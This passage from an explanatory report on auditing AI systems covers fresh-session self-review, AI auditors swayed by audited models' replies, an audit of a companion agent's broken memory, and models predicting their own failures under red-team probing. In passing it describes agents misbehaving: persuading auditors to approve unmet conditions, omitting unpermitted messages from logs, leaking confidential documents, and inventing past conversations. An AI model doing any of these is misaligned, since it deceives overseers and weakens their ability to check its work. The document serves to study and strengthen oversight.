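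Gemini ignored 15 of these 18 false rejections and returned the same correct answer. In the other three cases, it accepted the criticism and replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one of these, it changed the correct answer, 17, to 7 after the reviewer objected with an irrelevant fact about circles through the points of a triangle. If Gemini had given in all 18 times and ended up with a wrong answer each time, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it had without any review. The rate of damage can therefore be low even when the reviewer is bad, if the model under review ignores most of its false rejections.

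Khullar and colleagues found models too lenient with their own work, while Tanveer found one, Gemini, too harsh. The setting probably explains part of the difference. Gemini judged its solution outside the conversation that had produced it, without the structure that triggers leniency. But it was a small model and had to look for faults in mathematics it only partly understood, and a new session doesn't give a model the skill to tell real faults from imagined ones.

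The other model may have done better because it came from a different family or because it was better at math, and Tanveer's comparison doesn't separate the two. Rate limits also cut off 16% of its reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. This can only have lowered its detection rate, and it may have hidden some false rejections. The gain from 52% to 64% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 58% and 64% could be. Using a reviewer from another family didn't help when the reviewer was too weak. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected two answers and changed none.

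### What a new session removes

The most direct effect of a new session is that the work appears to come from the user instead of the model. Tsui tested whether this alone matters in two models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each model, Tsui measured the average difference in internal activity between reading an error as its own and reading the same error as the user's. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, although the text had not changed. Random changes of the same size mostly had no such effect. Subtracting a difference measured on school mathematics problems also worked on other sets of problems. The models therefore seem to have a general internal signal for whose text they are reading, which affects whether they correct errors in it.

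A new session also removes material that can anchor the model's judgement, which is early information that tends to pull later judgements towards itself. In the old conversation, the model has its plan, its reasons for each choice and its announcement that the job is done, all of which suggest that the work is fine. Song considers anchoring the main cause of poor self-review, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment did not measure anchoring, and the single review in the old session did about as well as the one in the new session.

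The length of the old conversation may also make reviews worse. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, warns that a model's performance degrades as its context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up. Song estimates that a production session often exceeds 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a new session that reviews only the finished work needs about 5,000. If length does make reviews worse, a new session would help even a model with no bias towards its own work.

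### What it costs

A reviewer who receives neither the old conversation nor the original request does not know the purpose of the work. Song's experiment did not detect any harm from this. The new session that also received the original request did worse than the one without it, 23.8% against 28.6%, though the difference falls just short of significance. In the follow-up, Song gave the same 30 pieces to models from other developers, with and without the request. Withholding it raised F1 by 3.0 points for the cheapest model and 2.2 for a stronger one, and made practically no difference for the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the 3.0-point figure depends on how one counts failed sessions. One possible explanation is that a reviewer with the request checks the work against it point by point and pays less attention to everything else.

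These results don't show that reviewers do better without knowing what the work is for. The planted errors that Song gives as examples are visible without the request, because Saturday isn't a business day whatever the customer wanted. An experiment made of such errors can show the benefit of withholding the request but can hardly show the harm. Errors concerning the environment in which the work will run give a faint sign of that harm. The single review in the old session found 18% of them, compared with 13% in the new session. But the new session with the request found only 9%, so the request alone doesn't explain the difference.

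The other experiments let the reviewer see the task. Khullar and colleagues included the bug report in the new conversation, and Tanveer's reviewers had the mathematics problem. Showing the task is better for most audits. If the user changed the requirements during the work, the user also has to write down those changes, because an agent's summary of them would be another self-claim.

### How far the same model suffices

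A fresh session of the same model is enough when the model can recognise the fault and only the old conversation keeps it from reporting it. Claude Opus 4 recognised that leaking confidential documents is dangerous when it reviewed the action outside the conversation in which it had taken it, without a second opinion from another developer's model. There is good evidence for moving risk ratings and approval decisions to a new session, and doing so takes little effort.

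The case is weaker for finding errors, and it depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to return a final program. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 programs and broke 6, raising the share of correct programs from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three of its own and broke three, so its score stayed at 91.4%. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already made most of the possible checks while writing, since it took more than twice as long over the first draft.

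The experiments did not include a review in the old conversation, so the gain for GPT-5.5 may come more from the second look than from the new session. A different model was not always the better reviewer. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's score to 82.8%, in some cases by replacing a working solution with one that failed.

In a follow-up, Song measured how often different reviews found the same planted errors. For each pair of reviews, Song took all the errors that either one had found and calculated the share that both had found. That share averaged 52% for two reviews in separate new sessions and 60% for a review in a new session paired with one in the old session. If a new session led the model to find a different kind of error, the second figure should be clearly lower than the first, but it is higher. Song's reviewer seems to have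 found much the same errors in both the old session and new ones.

Running the same model again therefore has limited value. In Song's first run, two new-session reviews by the same model together found 43% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so using a stronger reviewer may matter more than mixing models. A model can also miss an error that comes from its training, no matter how many new sessions are run.

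A fresh session also can't check claims against evidence it doesn't have. Song used Cross-Context Review on the paper about the method. One new session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session, which concentrated on the 15 references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of them. The published version still credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake by checking every citation against its source.

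## An auditor that hears the audited system's explanation before its verdict

An auditor in a fresh session starts without the audited system's explanations, but it sees them if the system can respond to a draft finding. In 2026 Rohit Krishnan tested how such a response affects an AI auditor's verdict and reported the results in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon.

### Krishnan's experiment

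Krishnan had one model make decisions and another audit them. The 150 cases concerned procurement, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that describe a model's performance and limits). In every case, the policy set a condition that the available evidence did not quite meet, so the auditor should have approved none of them.

The audited model first wrote a decision packet containing its decision and the evidence for it. The auditor gave a first verdict in private. In most of the test groups, the audited model then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new admissible evidence.

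Krishnan's main measure was persuasion-induced false compliance, meaning cases where the auditor's first verdict was suspicious or noncompliant, the reply added no new admissible evidence, and the final verdict was "compliant" or "compliant with caveats". This happened in 12% of cases. Without a reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent, accept legitimate clarification and rely on admissible evidence, the 12% rate fell to 4%. False approvals of all kinds fell from about 11% to about 5%.

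These numbers come from a single run, and the post doesn't name the models or give the number of cases behind each percentage. An auditor that wrongly approved 12% of such cases would make no mistakes in 25 cases about 4% of the time, so the contrast with the no-reply group is suggestive but not conclusive. If the other groups also had 25 cases, wrong approvals fell from three to one with the reminder, which could easily be chance.

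The cases were also built to be borderline, so the rates are weak evidence about routine decisions. Because no packet deserved approval, a reply could do harm but could never correct a wrong rejection, and a reminder that made the auditor ignore every reply would have scored perfectly.

### How an unmet condition becomes permission

In Krishnan's main example, the audited model is trying to certify a second model for release. The second model's average score passes the launch threshold, but it does worse on support requests from small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness matters unless someone has disclosed it or an approved measure covers it. The auditor first concluded that the packet gave some support for certification but didn't settle whether the weakness had been disclosed or covered.

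The audited model conceded that the record did not prove its strongest claim about how much the weakness mattered. It suggested certifying anyway, with explicit disclosure, and leaving the weakness to follow-up testing. The auditor's final verdict changed to compliant in one in eight cases.

The open condition was a reason to withhold approval in the first verdict. The reply presented it as something to mention alongside an approval, and in the final verdict the auditor accepted mentioning it as enough, although the evidence had not changed. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering".

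The final verdict, approval with a caveat, lets the release go ahead even if nobody ever writes the disclosure. One could defend it because the policy accepts disclosure and the audited model offered to disclose the weakness later. But the auditor could have accepted that offer by answering "not compliant until the model card discloses the weakness".

Models can discount a problem they have noticed even when nobody argues with them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and could answer that the evidence conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 claims where the evidence did conflict, and for 23 of those, its own list included evidence against the side it took.

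### Other judges under challenge

More controlled experiments also show, as Krishnan found, that a reply can change a verdict without improving it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each choose the better of two answers to 100 prompts. Two of the 200 decisions changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the models to reconsider. This makes it less likely that Krishnan's auditors changed their verdicts merely because they looked again.

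When the follow-up argued for the answer the judge had rejected, the judge changed 49% of its decisions. Where human preferences were available, 64% of these changes moved away from them. In another test, the follow-up argued for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's decision, so it sometimes supported that decision. The judge then changed only 19% of its decisions, with no net movement towards the answer the follow-up favoured. The 49% figure is more relevant to audits because an audited system that replies to an adverse finding will usually argue against it.

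On pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed, 75% of decisions changed, compared with 43% on the rest. Krishnan's borderline cases may be vulnerable for the same reason. The judges' stated confidence was always at least 70 out of 100, so it didn't help identify the unstable decisions.

Both of those models are now old, but newer ones behaved similarly in a peer-reviewed study. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then answered each review with a confident reply that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 on a ten-point scale, and none fell. The study gives the share that rose as 81% in one place and 89% in another.

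*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers at the same conference raised 17% of their scores in 2024 and 23% in 2025 after authors replied. They seem much harder to move, even though real authors could offer new evidence. But part of the gap arises because the human reviewers could only give scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so they couldn't record a half-point rise. Many also never joined the discussion.

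How an auditor receives the reply also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions, then showed each a different answer from another model, with the full reasoning. When a model had been wrong, the other answer was right. The other answer came either as a user's follow-up or side by side with the model's own answer, for the model to choose between them.

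| Format | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in the conversation | 45% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |

These averages give a rough idea of when replies are worth hearing. Suppose an auditor makes 100 adverse findings, 80 of them correct, and the audited system contests them all. An auditor that responded like these models in conversation would drop about 36 correct findings and 13 wrong ones. With the side-by-side format, it would drop about 25 correct findings and 11 wrong ones. Replies would remove more wrong findings than correct ones only if fewer than about 60% of the original findings were correct, or 64% in the side-by-side format. The estimate assumes that replies consist of argument alone, as they did in these tests, but an audited system can sometimes offer something better.

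### The case for a right of reply

Auditors sometimes misread the work they review. Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied models that wrongly reported errors in solutions people had verified as correct. In a manual check of 50 of these false alarms, 82% were simply wrong. Tanveer's self-reviewer also rejected many correct answers. If an auditor like this never hears the audited system's reply, its mistakes go uncorrected.

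More lenient verdicts are not always worse. Mazaheri found that models raised fewer false alarms when their context already contained a completed audit and repair. The models had become less ready to report errors, but their ability to tell good work from bad had not detectably changed. A reply might have the same effect on an auditor, which would help if the auditor had been flagging too much and do harm otherwise. Krishnan's experiment included no sound decisions, so it can't show whether auditors became less ready to report errors or worse at telling good decisions from bad. Measuring both would require adding cases where the decision was right but the packet left out a fact that only the audited model had.

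The audited system may well have a fact that the auditor lacks. For example, an auditor could reject a purchase as unapproved because nobody gave the auditor the register that records the approval. The best evidence for hearing the system's explanation comes from Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports, and hid test claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. In later rounds, an AI agent that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and the specialist ruled on the dispute. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the evidence requirement can't explain the whole improvement.

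A reply from only one side is riskier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that judges with no argument to read sometimes worked out a mistaken rule and rejected the right answer, while judges who heard one side accepted plausible but wrong accounts. Human judges have a similar problem. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With two advisers on opposite sides, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. An audit could have a second model defend the auditor's finding against the reply.

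Putting a person in charge of the conversation doesn't solve the problem either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The harder they pushed, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answers. Walsh recommends validating answers outside the chat.

### When an objection should fall

Krishnan's reminder is the easiest safeguard to add, but it may not work with every model. *SWAY* (2026) found that a plain instruction against sycophancy had widely varying effects and made one Llama model more sycophantic. Having models reason through the opposite assumption worked better for most of them, but it made Claude Haiku, which already resisted users' views, overcorrect. An auditor that overcorrects would dismiss even fair replies from the audited system.

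Krishnan also proposes that once the auditor objects that a condition lacks support, the final verdict can become compliant only if the audited system supplies admissible evidence that meets the condition, or the auditor explicitly withdraws the condition and says why. In the model-card example, a promise of follow-up testing would not be enough. The auditor would have to see the disclosure or explain why the policy doesn't require it.

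The rule depends on what counts as admissible evidence, and the audited system's own records should not be enough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a proof based on omissions from a log. Suppose an agent sends two messages with permission and a third without, and omits the third from its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two permitted messages, so an auditor can't tell the two cases apart from the log alone. An independent gateway that records every message would reveal the third. An agent's record of its own approvals has the same weakness. The auditor can use a reply to find evidence, but should fetch that evidence from a source the agent can't edit.

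The rule works less well for replies that offer only good reasoning. Suppose an auditor rejects a $10,800 purchase because the policy requires three quotes for anything above $10,000. The agent replies that the policy counts prices before tax, which in this case was $9,000. Both facts were already in the packet, so the reply adds no evidence, but it is right, and the auditor can accept it by withdrawing the condition. If the auditor had instead overlooked the third quote in the packet, the condition would still apply and the evidence wouldn't be new. It is unclear whether the rule would then let the auditor drop the objection.

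Krishnan recognises that real reasoning can matter without new evidence, and that a different analysis of the same facts might count as new evidence. A rule that had to anticipate every such case would also remove much of the benefit of using a language model, which can handle situations nobody foresaw.

A third ground for changing the verdict would cover the overlooked quote. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error in its evaluation before it changes its preference, so the auditor would have to point to the page it had missed. A general explanation would not be enough. When their judges changed a decision, the new justification usually had little in common with the old one, which looks more like building a new case than correcting a mistake. A fresh session could check the claimed error by reading the objection and the correction side by side, the format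 in which Kim and Khashabi found the best balance of good and bad changes.

Withdrawing a condition also needs a check, because an auditor swayed by a reply can drop a condition as easily as it can add a caveat. The rule doesn't prevent this, but it puts the decision on record, so whoever is responsible for the policy can review the withdrawn conditions without rereading every audit.

A designer also has to decide how much of the auditor's reasoning the audited system may see. After the reminder, all of Krishnan's remaining failures were in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could read its full rationale. The rationale showed the audited model exactly which question was still open. Without it, the audited model would find it harder to aim its reply at that question, but also harder to spot a misreading by the auditor. One compromise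 is to disclose the unmet condition and the facts the auditor relied on, but not how close the auditor was to approving.

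## A companion agent's account of itself, checked against its logs and code

An auditor who won't accept an AI system's explanation as evidence has to look elsewhere. When Ash claimed to have reset an email account, an auditor could check the mailbox. The place to look is less obvious when a system claims that it understands someone, or that its conversations have changed it. Companion agents, which are chatbots built for an ongoing relationship instead of particular tasks, often make claims like these. In September 2026, the developers of a companion agent named Lita published an audit of its account of itself.

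Lita talked in Japanese with nine of its developers' colleagues on Slack for about a month. It could bring up a subject itself after a few minutes of silence. The nine users then filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and their ratings did not reveal that most of Lita's memory had failed to work as designed.

### What the memory was supposed to do

Lita's memory had three layers. Long-term memory held facts from past conversations. The user model held observations about how each person behaved. The self-narrative held Lita's notes about itself. Lita drew these notes from everyday subjects such as a washing machine or frozen dumplings.

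Long-term memory only had to store and retrieve facts. The user model and the self-narrative were supposed to accumulate, so that a recurring trait would outlast a passing remark. Whenever Lita wrote a new entry, the memory program compared it with the stored ones. If two entries matched, the program would merge them, count one more observation and raise the merged entry's confidence score. In the self-narrative, each entry started at 0.3, each merge added 0.1, and an entry counted as settled at 0.7.

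When one of Lita's stores was full, the program removed the entry with the lowest confidence. Every prompt also included the eight self-narrative entries with the highest confidence.

### The audit procedure

The audit went through five steps:

1. Turn the self-description into testable claims. The developers had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft seven statements about Lita from Lita's own memory, for example that it is sensitive to sound and rhythm.
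2. Ask where the evidence for each claim would lie. It may be in the agent's behaviour, in its machinery or in the user.
3. Compare the users' ratings with the logs and the source code.
4. If a mechanism failed, replay the recorded history with the faulty part replaced, to estimate what the mechanism would have done.
5. Report each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and give a reason for every unresolved one. The reason separates claims that nobody checked from claims that the check could not settle.

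Claude drafted the statements, so Lita did not choose the claims its users would judge it on. But Claude worked entirely from Lita's writing and generalised from it, and none of the seven statements closely matches any single entry in the store. A user who rejected a statement was rejecting Claude's summary, and may never have heard Lita say anything like it.

Who can check a claim depends on where the evidence is. Anyone who reads the chats can count how often Lita mentions sounds. Only the user can say whether they feel understood. The evidence of whether the user model has accumulated anything is in the program and its logs, which users never see.

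### Two layers that never accumulated

Four of the seven statements concerned Lita's style and three concerned its relationships. The nine users agreed with the stylistic statements in 26 of 36 answers (72%) and with the relational ones in 6 of 27 (22%). All nine chose a stylistic statement as the one that represented Lita best. The developers sorted the statements into these two groups after users had rated them, but a co-author who had not seen the ratings sorted all seven the same way.

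The users also rated Lita's memory fairly well. "Remembered what we talked about before" scored 67% of the way up the scale, and "understood my interests" scored 50%.

The logs showed 839 writes to memory. All 253 long-term facts were still there at the end, and Lita had retrieved 39 of them more than once. The user model had received 402 writes and the self-narrative 184, but every entry in both still had its initial confidence of 0.3. The program had not merged any entries in a month.

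The fault was in the test for a match, which both layers shared. The program split each entry into words at spaces and matched two entries only if they had at least three words in common. Japanese text normally has no spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word. Even two identical entries would have had only one word in common. The developers compared all 1,225 pairs of the 50 entries left in the self-narrative and found no shared words.

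Writing the entries in English might have hidden the problem without solving it. Nearly all the self-narrative entries opened with one of two stock phrases, and most ended with a phrase meaning "I realized". The English versions of these phrases could easily have supplied three shared words, and the program might have merged entries that had nothing else in common.

Because every entry had the same confidence, the program could not distinguish established traits from passing remarks. It discarded the oldest entry whenever a store was full. The eight self-narrative entries in each prompt were the oldest ones remaining, not the best established. The developers had planned a weekly consolidation step, called "sleep", and a routine for pruning weak entries, but the deployed code never started either one.

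The user model discarded 73.6% of its observations. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked most and 10 of 15 about the person who talked least. The developers conclude that such a store loses most about its most engaged users. This is partly because a store limited to ten or twelve entries per person must discard a larger share of a longer record. Working merges would have saved some space, but the developers did not replay this layer, so it is unknown how much of the loss the fault caused.

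Other developers have had memory fail without an error message. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one route through IBM's assistant CUGA never wrote to memory. An early evaluation found that memory had no significant effect, and the team later discovered that the store had never grown beyond its starting contents. The team now recommends checking that the number of stored entries increases. Lita would have passed that check, because its program wrote to memory all month. The missing merges were visible only in the confidence values and observation counts.

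### One claim from statement to verdict

One of Claude's statements, that Lita is changed through its conversations with everyone, came from the chapter on growth in Lita's self-narrative. Lita had written many separate notes there, each about a single occasion, because it was prompted to record what it had noticed about itself. The prompt also included the notes' two stock openings as examples. The developers first thought the uniform style was a habit of the underlying model, but they dropped that explanation when they found the phrases in their own prompt.

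One of the nine users agreed with the statement, and five neither agreed nor disagreed. The users could not judge it well, because it was about everyone's conversations and each user knew only their own.

The self-narrative was the part of the program meant to make such change last. But it never merged two notes, so no insight became better established after Lita wrote it. The developers therefore report that consolidation did not work as designed.

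The logs contradict the designed mechanism, but they leave open whether Lita changed in some other way. New notes still entered the store, some of them reached the prompt, and facts from old conversations came back in later ones. Any of these could have altered how Lita talked. One user wrote that Lita was fixated on sound and that its topics became skewed in the later period. That is a change of sorts, but the conversations didn't necessarily cause it. To settle this, the developers would have to compare Lita's replies to similar messages early and late in the month, with and without the stored notes.

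The table sets this verdict beside the others. Percentages show how far up the scale the average answer was, so 50% is neutral.

| Claim | Where the evidence lies | Users' rating | Logs and code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unusual meaning in small everyday events | Behaviour | 80.6% | Not checked | Unresolved |
| Is sensitive to sound and rhythm | Behaviour | 72.2% | Sound words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported as a tendency in behaviour |
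| Remembered past talks | Machinery | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept | Supported |
| Understood my interests | Machinery | 50.0% | 73.6% of observations discarded, no merges | Designed accumulation contradicted, understanding by other routes unresolved |
| Is changed through conversations with everyone | User | 1 of 9 agreed | No merges | Designed consolidation contradicted, change by other routes unresolved |
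| Understood me | User | 24.1% | No direct record | Unresolved |

The fivefold difference is weaker support for the claim about sound than it seems, because Lita's messages were more than twice as long as the users' and had more room for any kind of word. After adjusting for length, the developers found that Lita used sensory words in general about twice as often as the users. That still supports a habit of talking about sounds, but it isn't evidence that Lita is sensitive to them in any other way.

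Only two of Claude's seven statements were checked against the records. The other five, including the one users rated highest, remain unresolved.

### Why satisfied users can't confirm hidden machinery

Users notice when Lita mentions a trip they described last week, and they may notice when it forgets. But when the program discards an observation, nothing in the conversation shows it. Users therefore see only the memories that come up, and they can't tell whether those come from a layer that accumulates or from one that only stores facts.

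The developers suspect that users gave the whole memory credit for the part that worked. They could not test this because the questionnaire was anonymous, so they could not match ratings to logs. The low relational ratings may also have other causes. Seven of the nine users typically talked to Lita for less than five minutes at a time, and people may want to know someone longer before they say that person understands them. The wording of the question also evidently affects the answer, since "Understood my interests" and "understood me" scored 50% and 24% although both depended largely on the user model.

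In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) tested the link between memory and satisfaction more directly, in a larger experiment. They ran a diary companion for four months with 40 users and randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups. Accuracy on standard recall tests ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across the set-ups, but average satisfaction was practically the same. Every set-up included a summary of earlier conversations, so the result applies only to memory beyond that summary, and users might still notice if the companion had no memory at all.

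The experiment also suggests why users might not notice better memory. With the full history available, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about things that users had alluded to, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. In almost a quarter of those replies, the model instead invented details of a past conversation. A user who judged the memory by the replies could underrate a memory that held the full history, or mistake invented details for real memories. Sumida and colleagues found higher satisfaction in sessions where the model picked up on a user's allusion, but this was a correlation in 48 sessions.

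Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users rated a chatbot as more competent with each session, whether or not it personalised its replies. Users' expectations may contribute. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told participants that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles. The participants expected to do better, although no AI was involved. An agent that keeps telling its users how much it remembers might raise their expectations in the same way, but the Lita audit did not measure this.

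Asking an agent what it remembers isn't enough to check its memory, because it may leave things out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers for *MemoSync*, and seven of them checked a coding agent's memory this way. The researchers built a tool that checks after each turn whether the agent followed its stored rules, and labels each finding as self-reported or audit-found. The audit can catch violations that the agent didn't mention, but it runs in a branch of the same conversation rather than in a fresh session.

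Reading the memory store directly is better. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the users had told it. An outsider can make the same comparison to check whether stored entries are faithful. Lita could also list its memories on request, but a list of current entries doesn't show what the program discarded or whether any entry gained weight over time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some teams learn more from a "memory diff", which shows what changed in the store between two turns. A series of these diffs would have shown that Lita's old entries disappeared and that no confidence value ever rose.

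### What a working test would have done

To find out how much the fault mattered, the developers reran the merging procedure on the 184 self-narrative entries in their original order, with GPT-4o deciding which entries matched. They tried two criteria. Under the strict one, two entries match if they record the same discovery. Under the looser one, they match if the new entry adds nothing new about Lita, even if one is about dumplings and the other about a washing machine.

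| Matching test | Merges | Entries discarded | Entries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, strict | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, looser | 47 | 87 | 2 |

The strict criterion would have left Lita almost unchanged. Under the looser one, the program would have merged about a quarter of the entries, but only two would have become settled in a month. The developers suggest that a memory like this should compare what each episode implies about the agent, because the agent can always find a new episode to write about.

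To check GPT-4o's decisions, two human coders independently judged the same 100 pairs of entries. They agreed little more than chance would predict. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02 for the looser criterion and 0.08 for the strict one. Under the looser criterion, one coder found 36 matches and the other found 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists, about as many as if both had marked pairs at random at those rates.

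GPT-4o agreed with each coder somewhat better, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.29. This doesn't make it the better judge, since there was no reliable answer to check it against. On the 58 pairs where the coders agreed with each other, they endorsed only 41% of the matches GPT-4o found. The coders may have read the instructions differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that many rating tasks have several defensible answers for this reason.

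The developers then estimated how GPT-4o's errors would affect the replay. When they treated the coders' shared judgements as correct, the estimated share of merged entries rose from 25.5% to 37.5%, with a plausible range from 22% to 56%. Using one coder's judgements alone gave 52%, and using the other's gave 63%. The number of settled entries rose from two to between five and eleven. The estimates rose even though many of GPT-4o's matches were doubtful. GPT-4o had rejected about 93% of all pairs, so even a small proportion of wrong rejections added more merges than the doubtful matches took away.

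The wording of the criterion mattered just as much. Among the 15 most similar pairs, three phrasings of the looser criterion produced match rates of 100%, 7% and 40%, and the developers adopted the phrasing that produced 40%. Translating the prompt into English reduced the match rate from 5.8% to 0.3% on the same 398 pairs.

The replay therefore can't show how much better a repaired Lita would have been. It also kept the original entries fixed, whereas working merges would have changed Lita's prompts and so its later entries. The finding that the program never merged anything still holds, because it is based on confidence values that never changed and a few lines of code, neither of which depends on anyone's judgment.

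### Outside the agent, inside the company

Lita had little influence over this audit. It wrote the text of its memories, but the audit depended on the confidence values and observation counts, which ordinary program code set. Lita did not draft the claims or reply to the findings. However, the people who examined Lita had also built it. They chose which claims to check, and both coders co-wrote the study.

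They reported a fault that reflects badly on their own work, which is some reason to trust them, but not to expect the same candour from a company with a product to sell. Their position also gave them access to logs and code that no user had. An outside auditor would need the same access, records that reveal any tampering, and an employer other than the developer.

The results on what users believed are tentative. All nine users were colleagues of the developers, used language models in their work, and had only brief contact with Lita. The audit also covered only one agent in one language, and no comparison group used an agent whose memory worked. These limits don't weaken the diagnosis of the matching test, which would have failed in the same way with many more Japanese-speaking users.

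One of the nine users used the questionnaire's free-text section to submit an analysis of their own logs written by another company's model. The developers recorded the submission as an event but did not treat the analysis as testimony. A model given only conversation logs can detect a fixation on sound, but it can't find a faulty matching test in a program it hasn't seen.

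## Asking a model about its own failures and states

Lita's developers found out why its memory failed by reading a few lines of code. Nobody can do the same for the language model underneath such a system, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, which people can only partly interpret. Asking the model is easier, and its answers might contain information about itself that nobody else has. An outsider can check the model's prediction about its own behaviour by running the model, and can check its report on a finished task as far as the task left evidence, but can hardly check its report of an inner state.

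### Predicting its own answers

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, then checked the predictions by running each model several times on both versions. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked separately to predict the effect of the edit, both models said it wouldn't change their answer.

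In a coding task, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its program would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but only one of five programs did. It had reasoned that programmers nearly always use one of these functions for this kind of problem, so anyone who knew how programmers work could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about Claude.

Raw accuracy can be misleading here. A model whose answer changes in 5% of cases would be right 95% of the time if it always predicted no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtracted from each model's score the score of a simple rule that uses the model's overall rates but ignores the particular example. They call the difference skill, and zero means that the model does no better than the rule. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. That is modest, but it is a larger share of the possible gain than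 it looks, because a model could only reach the nominal maximum of 1 if the simple rule scored zero.

Training helped a little. The researchers rewarded three open models for correct predictions about themselves, and the average skill of all three rose when the training covered many types of question. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 0.108 to 0.120. Llama 3.1 8B began slightly below zero and reached 0.070 with training on a single type of question.

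### Blind spots and breaking points

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether self-reports would help an auditor. They used Petri, a framework in which an auditor model talks to a target model and tries to provoke unsafe behaviour. The target first read one of 100 scenarios and answered three questions: what it was uncertain about, what it might miss, and what combination of pressures would push it past its limits. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received these answers and planned its attack. The target kept no memory of having given them.

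After up to ten turns, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the target's conduct without seeing the self-report. It then read the self-report and, if the target had done anything concerning, judged whether at least one of the predicted failures had happened.

| Target | Named a specific weakness | Auditor used the report | A predicted failure happened | Same, average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 69% | 56% | 53% |
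| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 89% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 75% | 53% | 51% |

The last column averages 13 trained versions of each model. The margin of error on a single version is about ten percentage points, so training had no clear effect on how often the predictions came true.

A match rate of about half is hard to interpret because, in most cases, the auditor based its attacks on the reports. An auditor that targets a reported weakness is more likely to find that weakness than any other, so some matches may reflect the auditor's choice of attacks more than the model's ability to predict its own failures. A stricter test would withhold the report from the auditor. A comparison with the match rate for a list of weaknesses written by a different model for the same scenario would also help.

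The reports made little difference to the audits. Llama and Qwen behaved slightly worse when the auditor had their self-reports, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. As a side effect of training, the trained versions of GPT-OSS behaved worse on average than the original, even when the auditor had no report.

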